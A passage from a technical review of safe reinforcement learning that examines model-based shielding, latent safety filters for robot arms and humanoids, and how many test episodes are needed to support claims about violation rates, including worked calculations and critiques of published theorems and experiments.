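| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield cut violations by 97% in Kung Fu Master but by only 21% in Enduro, a racing game in which the rule is not to crash. Two model-free agents with no safety method had fewer violations in Enduro (129,012 and 108,000) than the shielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli don't know why, but suggest that Dreamer may suit this game less well.

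Each agent was trained only once in each game, so differences in the table could be due to luck rather than the shield. A run's best score is especially noisy because it depends on a single episode. The Lagrangian agent used default settings from Safety Gym, a different set of environments, which may explain some of its poor results.

Goodall and Belardinelli also acknowledge that reward and safety were well aligned in these games and might not be elsewhere. In Kung Fu Master, for example, the safety rule forbids losing energy or a life, which a player trying to score would avoid anyway. Goodall and Belardinelli add that there are few guarantees early in training, because the agent has to learn the world model, the critics and the backup policy from scratch.

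### Continuous control

The next tests, in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), used three Safety Gym tasks in which safety and reward conflict. In these tasks, a simulated robot uses images from a front camera to reach goals among hazards.

The original method gave very uneven rewards there, probably because the two policies counteracted each other. If the shortest route to the goal crosses a hazard, the task policy keeps steering towards the hazard and the backup policy keeps braking, so the robot never takes the detour. The task policy learned only from reward, so its training did not discourage it from proposing the short route.

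They tried three ways to train the task policy to account for safety. The simplest subtracts a fixed multiple of the expected future cost from the return. Another also gives less weight to an action's reward if the action is less safe than the backup policy's choice. The last shrinks the reward of simulated futures that contain a violation towards zero, so that the policy doesn't learn to earn reward by unsafe routes.

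Over five runs per task, all three versions had between 41% and 63% fewer violations during training than a Dreamer agent with a Lagrangian penalty. Their final reward was also lower, by 5–10% on the easiest task and 21–48% on the other two. Even the best result on the easiest task involved 9,354 violations in a million frames. In a run of 10 million frames, the version with the simple penalty became unstable, while the other two were more stable. Goodall and Belardinelli think their agents may eventually match the Lagrangian agent's reward, but say this needs more study.

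The 2024 paper also restates the model condition for continuous states. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted next-state distributions must be at most ε²/(2n²) everywhere. This implies a total variation error of at most ε/(2n), so unlike the 2023 condition, it leaves enough room for sampling error.

This condition is severe. With ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the limit is 0.0000045. Suppose a robot's next position varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the model gets the standard deviation right but the average slightly wrong. To meet the limit, the model's average must be within 0.03 millimetres of the true average. Other researchers have worked out how much data this takes for some simple kinds of motion, but no such result is available for a world model that learns from images.

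### A limit on each window is not a limit on the episode

Even if every estimate were exact, approximate model-based shielding would limit only the risk over the next 30 steps. An agent that took the maximum permitted 10% risk of a violation in every 30 steps would have only a 3% chance of completing a 1,000-step episode without one (0.9 to the power of 1,000/30).

Goodall and Belardinelli's later method, RECREG, instead divides a total risk budget B among the steps of an episode. Each step t gets a limit b_t, and the limits must add up to no more than B. The shield approves the task policy's action at step t only if the risk of ever violating the specification, assuming the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards, is below b_t.

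If a violation happens after the shield has approved at least one action, only the backup policy acted between the last approved action and the violation. The limit for that approved action covers its own risk and the risk of everything the backup policy does next. The sum of the limits therefore covers all such violations, whatever the task policy has learned. From this, Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the risk of a violation in the whole episode is at most B.

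The printed theorem has a gap. It allows the backup policy to carry a risk of up to B from the starting state but leaves this risk out of the sum, even though a violation can happen before the shield has approved anything. For example, suppose B is 10%, with limits of 5% for each of the first two steps and zero after that. Suppose also that every first action has a 9.9% chance of causing a violation, and that the backup policy is perfectly safe afterwards. The shield rejects the task policy's first action, and the backup policy takes the 9.9% risk instead. If the agent survives, the shield can approve an action with a 4.9% risk at the second step. The total risk is 9.9% + 90.1% × 4.9%, or about 14.3%. The bound holds if the backup policy has practically no risk from the starting state, or if the designer subtracts that risk from the budget first.

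The version of RECREG that carries unused risk forward subtracts only each action's immediate risk from the budget. An agent with a 5% budget that takes an action with a 1% immediate risk has (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 4.04%, left if it survives. Dividing by 0.99 is correct because the remaining budget applies only in the 99% of cases where the agent survives.

### Three ways to check the budget

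RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains the risk of an action.

| Mode | Where the risk comes from | When the theorems promise safety |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the first episode |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated by counting transitions | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | A table of risks learned directly from experience | In the limit of endless training |

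In the model-based mode, the shield estimates the risk over a fixed horizon of H steps and approves an action only if that estimate is at most b_t − ε′, where ε′ is a margin for model error. The model's total variation error must be at most ε′/H for every action in every state. The number of visits needed for each action in each state grows with (H/ε′)² and the number of states. For a grid of 225 positions with five actions, a 10-step horizon and a risk budget of 2.5% spread equally over 250 steps, ε′ must be below 0.0001, so each action in each position needs roughly a trillion visits. The theorem is broadly correct for small environments, but no experiment comes near the amount of data it requires at such strict limits.

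Under another theorem, which covers all three modes, the task policy converges to the best one that the step limits allow, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the updates to its estimates shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem does not cover how many violations happen before the policy converges. The requirement to keep trying every action is also hard to combine with safety, because some of those actions are dangerous.

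### Results in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on tasks with small state spaces, with ten training runs for each. They first compared its exact mode with probabilistic shielding, the 2025 method that divides its budget among the possible next states. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks in this comparison and met the safety requirement on three. On the fourth, 95.1% of episodes were safe, which is within measurement error of the required 96%. Probabilistic shielding did worse because the agent also had to learn how to divide its budget, which becomes difficult when there are many actions and next states.

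The two modes that learn were less reliable. Each fell short of the required average in four of the nine tasks, although some of the shortfalls were within the measurement error. The clearest shortfall was in a small version of Pac-Man, in which 99% of episodes should be safe.

| Mode | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Model-based | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Model-free | 89.4% | 0.912 |

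With exact probabilities, the agent was safe and earned almost the full reward. With a model learned by counting, it was nearly safe enough but hardly attempted the task. The model-free agent earned a good reward but had violations in 10.6% of episodes, more than ten times the permitted rate. All three used the same specification and shielding rule, so the differences come from what the agents had to learn.

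The agents also relied on a shortcut that is available only in small environments. In the grid world whose rule has a 22-state automaton, the agent's movement does not depend on the automaton, so the program can reuse each observed move for all 22 states. Without this reuse, the model-free agent learned its backup policy much more slowly and was less safe.

### Results from images

For images, RECREG uses the same kind of world model as approximate model-based shielding and again samples 512 futures. Goodall and Belardinelli tested two rules on the Atari game *Seaquest*, training five agents with each method per rule. The first rule combines several requirements that are mostly consistent with good play, and the second sets a 30-step deadline for surfacing with a diver. The table gives violations per 10,000 steps.

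| Method | First rule: reward | First rule: violations | Deadline: reward | Deadline: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| Lagrangian | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| Approximate model-based shielding | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

RECREG had the highest average reward, but the older shield had slightly fewer violations under both rules. The differences between the two shields are small compared with the variation between runs. Both reduced violations far more under the deadline rule than under the other rule.

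In the 2023 experiments on *Seaquest*, the shielded agent's best score was 30 times that of the unshielded one. The later experiments used five runs and compared average rewards, and the same shield brought no gain. The rules and settings were not identical, so this is not an exact replication, but it is a good reason not to rely on the earlier score.

In Safety Gym, RECREG reduced violations by about 90% or more on all three tasks compared with an unshielded agent, but it also reduced reward. On the easiest task, violations fell from 56 to 5 per 1,000 steps, and reward fell by 22%. On the other two, violations fell from 188 to 21 and from 84 to 4, and reward fell by about 60%. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the shielded agents still averaged 4 to 21 violations per episode, depending on the task.

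These experiments set a risk limit of 0.01 at every step instead of a risk budget for the episode. The limits add up to 10 over a Safety Gym episode and 270 over a *Seaquest* episode of 27,000 steps, the maximum length. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee about an episode with these settings. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing the step limits freely gives up the guarantee. The printed algorithm also leaves no margin for model error. With a limit of 0.01, it accepts up to 5 unsafe futures out of 512, the same cut-off as in 2023. Because the listed margin ε′ is also 0.01, the theorem's rule would accept an action only if the estimated risk were zero.

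### The price of a real budget

Suppose a designer wants at most a 1% chance of a violation in an episode of 1,000 steps. Divided equally, that allows each step a risk of 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001. If the shield samples m futures and none is unsafe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's risk is about 3/m. Showing that the risk is within the limit therefore takes about 300,000 futures before every action, all of them safe. With 512 safe futures, the bound is about 0.6%, nearly 600 times the limit.

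A confidence of 95% at each step is also too low for a whole episode, because 1,000 checks would produce many errors. For 95% confidence in all 1,000 checks at once, the shield would need about a million simulated futures without a violation for each action. A robot taking ten actions a second would have to simulate ten million futures a second. A budget that carries unused risk forward would help at the few steps where the agent needs to take a larger risk, but the shield would still have to confirm that every other step is almost risk-free.

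Faster computers could eventually provide the samples, but the model's error at each step would also have to be below about 0.0000003 in every state to keep its total error below 0.00001 over a 30-step horizon. That is 10,000 times stricter than the condition of 0.003, which nobody can check from images today.

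## Do learned safety filters work from cameras and on real robots?

Safety filters that learn from camera images have prevented most of the spills a real robot arm would otherwise have caused, without a hand-written description of how spills happen. These filters have no overall safety guarantee. They fail when the world model's predictions are wrong or the latent state omits the hazard, and some block many safe actions. Results on walking robots are weaker so far. A humanoid with a camera-based filter trained in simulation hit the obstacle eight times in ten tests.

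### Reachability inside a world model

Latent shielding checks the futures that the task policy would produce. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead checks whether the robot could still avoid failure if it acted as safely as possible from now on. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) moves this computation into the latent space of a world model, so it needs only recorded images and actions.

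People first mark the recorded images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table. A failure classifier, ℓ, then learns to give a positive number to latent states from safe images and a negative number to those from failures. It recognises only failures that have already happened. The safety value, V, also covers failures that have become unavoidable:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }

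Here z is the current latent state, z′ is the next state the world model predicts after action a, and E is the average over the model's predictions. Taking the maximum selects the safest action, while the minimum tracks the lowest safety margin over time. If the model predicts a single future for each action, V(z) is the lowest safety margin the robot will ever reach when it acts as safely as possible.

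Suppose the robot has just yanked up the closed end of an open bag of sweets. Nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ = 1. But every action now leads to a spill, where V = −1, so the value of the current state is min(1, −1) = −1.

The latent state has hundreds of numbers or more, so no program can compute V exactly. Nakamura and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which spares the robot any further accidents at this stage. They use a discounted version of the equation:

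V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }

Discounting gives the equation a single solution. Without it, a robot that can safely stand still forever could have any value between −1 and 1. But, as with a safety critic, discounting limits how early the warning comes. If the classifier's outputs are exactly 1 and −1, and an unavoidable failure is k steps away, the value is 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.95, this is positive when the failure is 14 or more steps away.

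At run time, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If that state's safety value is above a threshold ε, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, control passes to the backup policy, which has learned to choose the actions with the highest safety value. In theory ε can be zero, but engineers set it higher to allow for errors and delays. In the example, raising ε to 0.3 extends the warning from 13 steps to 20, which is about 1.3 seconds at 15 decisions a second.

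### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The car had only three state variables, so they could compute the correct classification of states on a grid. The filter, which received images and the car's heading, misclassified about 2.4% of states. Its backup policy kept the car safe from 240 of the 250 starting states where safety was possible, compared with 246 for a policy that received the exact state.

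In the next simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28, but the safety value had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%. With a more conventional safety critic, the failure rate was 28%. A stricter threshold lowered this to 22%, but the arm did not finish the task in 70% of runs.

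The real robot had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Because it would be extremely difficult to write equations for the soft bag and the sweets inside, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 attempts: 1,000 with random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 that spilled sweets. They labelled the spills by hand. The robot had two cameras and sensed its own position, but could not see where the sweets were inside the bag.

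They then trained a task policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a better policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it. The filter also worked with a human operator. It blocked a sharp upward pull and slowed sideways swings, but allowed a lift from the open end.

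The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the table had a black cloth. But it failed on two of three kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### When the world model is wrong

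A filter can only prevent outcomes that its world model can predict. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may still predict a safe future, so the robot gets no warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that also estimates how uncertain the world model is about each prediction and treats very uncertain predictions as failures. The backup policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards.

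They set the uncertainty threshold by conformal calibration. Suppose engineers hold back 99 familiar cases from training and sort their uncertainty scores. The score of a new case from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the order. A threshold at the 95th-lowest score therefore flags at most 5% of new familiar cases. The calculation does not require the world model to be accurate.

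It does require the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new ones together would not change their joint probabilities. This holds for independent draws from the same distribution, but can fail if the robot moves to a new kitchen or starts using a different policy. The probability is also an average over calibration sets, so a particular set may produce a worse threshold.

For an uncertainty-aware filter, this guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations but not how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses, because engineers have no representative sample of them.

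Even in familiar situations, an average prediction can hide a serious risk. If an action has an 80% chance of a state with value 1 and a 20% chance of a spill with value −1, the average is 0.6, and the action passes a threshold of 0.3. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, replace the average with the worst plausible prediction:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of min over f in F of E_f[V(z′)] }

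F is a set of alternative predictions, and a second network learns to find the most harmful one. The predictions in F must stay close to the world model's own in Kullback–Leibler divergence and must mostly lead to latent states that resemble the training data. Conformal calibration sets both limits. Steps within a run are not exchangeable, so Seo and Bajcsy use the highest score from each run and assume only that whole runs are exchangeable.

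The requirement that states resemble the training data is essential. In a simulated car task with random sideways pushes, the robust filter misclassified 2.3% of safe states as unsafe with the requirement and 75.9% without it, because the second network could then generate impossible accidents. The ordinary latent filter made the opposite error more often, classifying 33.7% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 6.6% for the robust filter.

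In a simulated pouring task, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another, and the sliding block's weight and friction changed from run to run. One task policy failed in 54% of runs with or without the ordinary filter. The robust filter cut its failure rate to 19% and raised its success rate from 44% to 73%.

Seo and Bajcsy tested the robust filter on a real robot that had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping or flipping it. They varied the friction by putting different kinds of tape on the spatula, and the filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. They calibrated it on only 50 recorded runs, too few for conformal calibration to guarantee an error rate below 1/51, or about 2%.

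They also point out that the search for harmful predictions moves away from the calibration data, which weakens the guarantee. No search can find an outcome that the world model hasn't learned to represent.

### When the latent state omits the hazard

Some hazards, such as overheating, are invisible to an ordinary camera. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem in experiments that included a real robot and a pot of wax on a hotplate. A filter trained on ordinary images could learn to avoid seeing the failure instead of preventing it. The researchers used extra sensor data during training so that the latent state would track temperature, and after training the robot needed only its ordinary sensors.

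Other hazards appear in the image but not in the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this in a simulated U-shaped maze. A planner used a world model to steer a ball to a goal, with one block placed at random in each episode. The world model received camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images showed the block.

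Each action consisted of five pushes. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked instead. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

- A classifier checks the latent state that the planner uses, from a world model trained without safety labels.
- The world model also learns to predict the safety labels, and the planner's latent state is replaced by the resulting one for the filter.
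- A separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone and produces a second latent state for the filter.

The planner was the same in all three cases. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter to accept at most 2% of hazards. For each calibration, they drew 598 hazards from held-out episodes and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest danger score. A new hazard from the same source then has at most an 11/599 chance, about 1.8%, of scoring below the threshold and passing. A poor classifier can also meet this limit, but usually only by rejecting more safe actions.

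| Latent state used by the filter | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Trained jointly with safety labels | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| From a separate safety encoder | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, these rates fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters had even fewer wall contacts, but they often kept the ball from making progress. With them, 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal ended with neither a goal nor a contact. For the planner runs, the separate encoder used a classifier that refused 19% of safe actions, not the one in the table's first two columns, which refused 16%.

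To find out why the planner's latent state worked so badly, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball and action, but the block was in a different place, so that the action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. The two latent states were almost identical, so the encoder had left out the block even though it was visible in the camera image. The filter with the separate encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

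This world model is trained to predict its next latent state and the action that led to it, without reconstructing the image. It can therefore do well on its training objective while ignoring a block that never moves. A model that must reconstruct images, such as the one in latent shielding, is penalized more for leaving the block out.

The results for block hazards also show that a filter can meet the 2% limit while accepting a large share of a rarer kind of hazard. All three filters accepted about 2% of all hazards, but the one on the planner's latent state accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. This is possible because conformal calibration limits only the average acceptance rate across all hazards, most of which involved walls here.

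Mootz and colleagues also propose a measure of how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a latent state. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. Suppose one cell contains 50 safe actions and one hazard. A filter that makes a single decision for each cell can reject the hazard only by refusing all 50 safe actions. The "overlap" is the share of safe actions that lie in such mixed cells, and they prove that it is the smallest share this kind of filter can refuse while still rejecting every hazard in the data.

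The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent state, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate encoder. These figures depend on cell size, so they are more useful for comparing latent states than as predictions. The filters in the table refused far fewer safe actions because they make finer distinctions than one decision per cell.

Even when Mootz and colleagues gave the same small classifier the exact positions of the ball and block, it rejected 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. The encoder probably put the information in a form the classifier could use more easily.

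All these results come from one simulated maze and one kind of world model. Mootz and colleagues did only one training run for the planner's latent states and one for the jointly trained ones. They also calibrated the filters on random actions, but a planner does not choose its actions at random. The exchangeability assumption therefore does not cover the planner runs, and the 2% limit is not proved for them.

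### Overrides that stall the task

A task policy and a backup policy can counteract each other and leave the task unfinished, as in approximate model-based shielding. Control barrier functions allow gentler corrections.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, adapted this idea to latent states. Let Q(z, a) be the safety value if the robot takes action a and then acts as safely as possible, and let b be the backup policy's action. The filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

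Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (Q(z, b) − ε)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a value of 0.65, with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the chosen action must have a value of at least 0.56. A switching filter would accept any action valued above 0.05. The barrier version therefore corrects the robot earlier, but by smaller amounts. It can check 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds.

The original latent filter's safety values are poorly suited to this. Its failure classifier jumps from "safe" to "failed", so most actions look equally safe until just before an accident. The new training method penalises overly steep changes in the classifier's output between safe and failed states, and needs no extra labels. In a simulated driving task, it reduced the average largest jump in one time step from 1.2 to 0.17.

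The safety value must also be accurate for actions that the task policy is likely to propose. The original method learned mostly from the backup policy's cautious behaviour, so the new one takes half its simulated experience from a task policy. This improves the corrections but makes the filter depend partly on which task policy its designers expect it to correct.

The researchers tested the filters on the Skittles task with a policy that had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

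| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Latent barrier function | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, the robot stalled every time it would otherwise have spilled, so it was safer but no more useful. The barrier function guided the arm to a safer grasp in most of these cases. It did worst from the starting position where the policy varied its grasp, stalling in 60% of trials. The researchers attribute this to corrections that sometimes moved the arm into positions the task policy had not learned to handle. They offer no formal safety guarantee.

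### Constraints chosen at run time

The filters described so far learn one definition of failure during training. But a household robot may need to keep crumbs away from one side of the table today and sweep them there tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define failure by showing the robot an image of the situation it should avoid.

The filter compares the current latent state with the latent state of an image showing the forbidden situation. Comparing them directly works poorly because two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to safety. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train another network to measure similarity in the features that matter, such as the positions of objects on the table. During training, they treat random images from the recorded data as the forbidden situation, so the safety value and backup policy learn to handle many possible constraints.

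Conformal calibration then determines how similar a state must be to count as a failure. A stricter setting keeps the objects further away, and users can change it without retraining the filter. The calibration covers only the similarity measure, but Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the learned safety value and assume that its errors are small.

In simulated driving, one adaptable filter kept the car safe for 92.4% of starting states, similar to the 90.8% for a filter trained for a single obstacle. In another test, a person used a real robot to sweep chocolates towards 30 different forbidden regions, and Agrawal and colleagues replayed the movements with the filter on. The chocolates were too close to the forbidden region in fewer than 2% of the recorded states.

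An image can be easier to provide than a formula, but the image alone doesn't show which of its features are forbidden. Here the designers chose object positions as the relevant feature and labelled them in 300 recorded runs. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the user's image resembles those in the world model's training data. A user could not rely on this filter to avoid a broken glass if that data contained only chocolates.

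### Walking humanoids

A walking robot has less time to recover from a bad action than an arm fixed to a table. One option is to use the safety filter only during training. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses a barrier function to correct unsafe actions in simulation and adds a reward for satisfying the barrier condition. The task policy learns to avoid hazards itself, then runs without a filter. The resulting policies avoided obstacles and climbed stairs on a Unitree G1 humanoid.

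This removes the run-time computation and the conflict between two policies, but it leaves no separate component to stop the robot if the learned policy makes a mistake. Designers also still have to write the barrier function for the simulator.

In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) kept the filter at run time and compared cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Li's filters change only the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. A separate controller moves the joints, so the filters do not have to learn to keep the robot upright. On the real G1, the filter ran on an external computer with a powerful graphics card.

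In simulation, the robot walked to a goal past up to two bins. It hit something in 49% of runs without a filter, 30% with a camera-based filter, 20% with lidar and 18% with both. Adding a world model to look one step ahead made little difference. Small gaps between these rates mean little, partly because the rates are not fully consistent. Li defines a success as a run without a collision, yet the unfiltered robot's success and collision rates add up to 104%.

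Li then tested the filters on the real robot before any training on real data. Li used the same ten arrangements for each filter, with a bin close to the robot's direct path.

| Filter | Reached the goal safely | Hit the bin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Lidar | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Camera and lidar | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The real test was harder than the simulated one, because the unfiltered robot hit the bin every time. Compared with no filter, the lidar filter reduced collisions by 59% in simulation and 70% on the real robot, while the camera filter reduced them by 39% in simulation and 20% on the real robot. With only ten tests each, these percentages are rough, but they suggest that distance measurements carried over from simulation better than images did. Li later fine-tuned the filters on 157 runs recorded while a person steered the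 robot by remote control.

Li trained the filters to keep the robot at least 1 metre from obstacles. In simulation, even with the best filter, the robot came within 0.84 metres of a bin's centre on average. Many runs without a collision must therefore have broken the distance rule, and the extra margin prevented crashes in those runs.

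## How much evidence is needed to show that an agent keeps its specification?

Researchers need about 3,000 independent test episodes without a violation to show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks its specification in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes. Published experiments often test each trained agent on 50 to 200 episodes, which is enough to reveal frequent violations but not to show that violations are that rare. The evidence needed also depends on what researchers count, how many times they repeat the training, and how closely the test resembles the environment where the agent will work.

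### What each measure hides

The number of violations per test episode depends on whether the episode continues after the first one. In Safety Gym it does, so a robot stuck on a hazard can collect hundreds of violations. Other environments end the episode at the first violation, so the same robot would have only one. Ending the episode is common for irreversible failures, according to *Core Concepts* in the guide to MASA-Safe-RL, a library of test environments. The share of episodes without a violation is the same under both conventions, but it doesn't distinguish a brief graze from 300 steps inside a hazard.

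Average cost can reflect severity. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of tasks built on the video game *Doom*, makes the cost of a fall rise with its height. But "safe" may only mean that the average stays below a limit. In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, a policy counts as safe if its average cost is below 25 per episode, so a policy with a cost of 24 in every episode would pass.

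Total violations in training grow with the length of training, so a fair comparison uses the same number of steps for every method. The total also doesn't show when the violations happened. An agent that commits a thousand violations in the first hour and none afterwards has a better record than one that keeps committing them at a low rate.

The number of shield interventions is weak evidence about safety. A shield may intervene only once in 1,000 steps because the policy rarely chooses dangerous actions, or because the shield misses most of them. To tell which, researchers have to check how many blocked actions were dangerous and how many dangerous actions got through.

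Safety figures also need a reward figure beside them. In one MASA-Safe-RL task, an agent manages a data buffer that must not run empty during 40 steps. Each step at the fast refill rate costs one point. Goodall and Belardinelli report these results:

| Agent | Reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −0.02 | 0% |
| RECREG with known probabilities | −21.4 | 95.1% |
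| Safe Exploration Mask | −40.0 | 100% |

Safe Exploration Mask, a method that suppresses actions it estimates to be risky, has a perfect safety record because it refilled at the fast rate on every step, but its reward is the worst possible. Researchers often report reward as a percentage of what an unshielded agent earns, but that percentage is meaningless here because the rewards are negative.

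The main measure should follow from the specification:

| Specification | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for the whole episode, with a required probability | Share of episodes without a violation | How long and how severe the violations were |
| Bounded safety over n steps | Share of n-step runs without a violation, from separate starting points | Share of whole episodes without a violation |
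| A limit on expected cost | Average cost per episode | Cost of the worst episodes |
| A failure set the agent must never enter | Number of entries, including under the worst disturbances testers can find | Which disturbances they tried |
| Safety while learning | Violations per training step | The total, and when violations occurred |

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy violates its specification in a fraction p of episodes. The chance that n independent episodes all go well is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies

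(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent test episodes without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A test of 1,000 episodes without a violation therefore supports a rate below 0.3%. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million such episodes.

A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Small samples leave a wide range of possible rates. For example, the humanoid with both camera and lidar hit the bin in two of ten tests, which is compatible with a true collision rate between 3% and 56%. To compare two methods, researchers need about 2,300 episodes of each for an 80% chance of telling a 2% violation rate from a 1% rate.

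An episode in the *Doom* tasks lasts one minute, so three million of them would take almost six years in real time. The simulator runs up to 50,000 steps a second and could finish them in about 35 hours. This speed makes the test practical, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator.

The reliability that standards demand of protective functions is even harder to show by testing. Showing a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours of operation without a failure, or 342 years for one robot and nearly three and a half years for a fleet of 100. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a conventional safety circuit from the known failure rates of its components, but they have no comparable data for the parts of a neural network.

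The formula assumes that testers chose the policy and the number of episodes in advance. Suppose an engineer saves 20 versions of a policy during training, each with a true violation rate of 5%, and tests each on 50 episodes. Each version has an 8% chance of finishing its test without a violation. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version does so is 80%. An engineer who picks such a version has to test it again on new episodes.

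Researchers can sometimes avoid sampling. In the 2021 Atari tests, the games were deterministic apart from variations in how they started. Giacobbe and colleagues ran each agent through every variation they considered, so their verdicts have no sampling error for that set of starts. With an exact model of a small environment, a program can compute the violation probability directly.

### When the episodes are too much alike

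A thousand episodes may hold much less information than the number suggests. Suppose a delivery robot completes 50 episodes on each of 20 street layouts. If it tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same layout, the effective number of independent episodes is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of episodes per layout and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same layout. With ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 episodes provide as much evidence as about 93 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If every episode on a layout has the same outcome, they provide only as much evidence as 20, and the bound is 14%. Adding layouts would help much more than running more episodes on the existing ones.

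The driving tests in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) use 50 deterministic episodes with fixed traffic, so running them again with the same policy would add no information. According to the paper, the test scenarios come from the same pool as the training scenarios, so the results do not measure how the car would handle unfamiliar roads.

A change in conditions weakens the bound, sometimes by an amount researchers can calculate. If no situation becomes more than k times as common as in the test, the violation rate can grow by at most a factor of k. Suppose a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van in one of every 1,000 test episodes, and the robot then moves to a district where this happens in one of every ten. Then k is 100, and a bound of 0.3% becomes 30%. If the situation never came up in the test, there is no bound. Conformal calibration has the same weakness.

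A policy that keeps learning after the test is also a new policy, and its clean record belongs to the old one.

### Why training runs count as well as episodes

Test episodes measure one trained policy, but most papers make a claim about a training method. The same method produces a different policy with each random seed, which is the number that determines the network's initial weights and the random choices during training.

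If one training run in five produces an unsafe policy, five runs will all produce safe policies 33% of the time. Even if researchers could judge each policy perfectly, five safe policies would only support the claim that fewer than 45% of runs produce unsafe ones. With ten safe policies, the figure is 26%. A company deploying one particular policy can concentrate on testing that policy, but if it retrains, it needs to know how often training fails.

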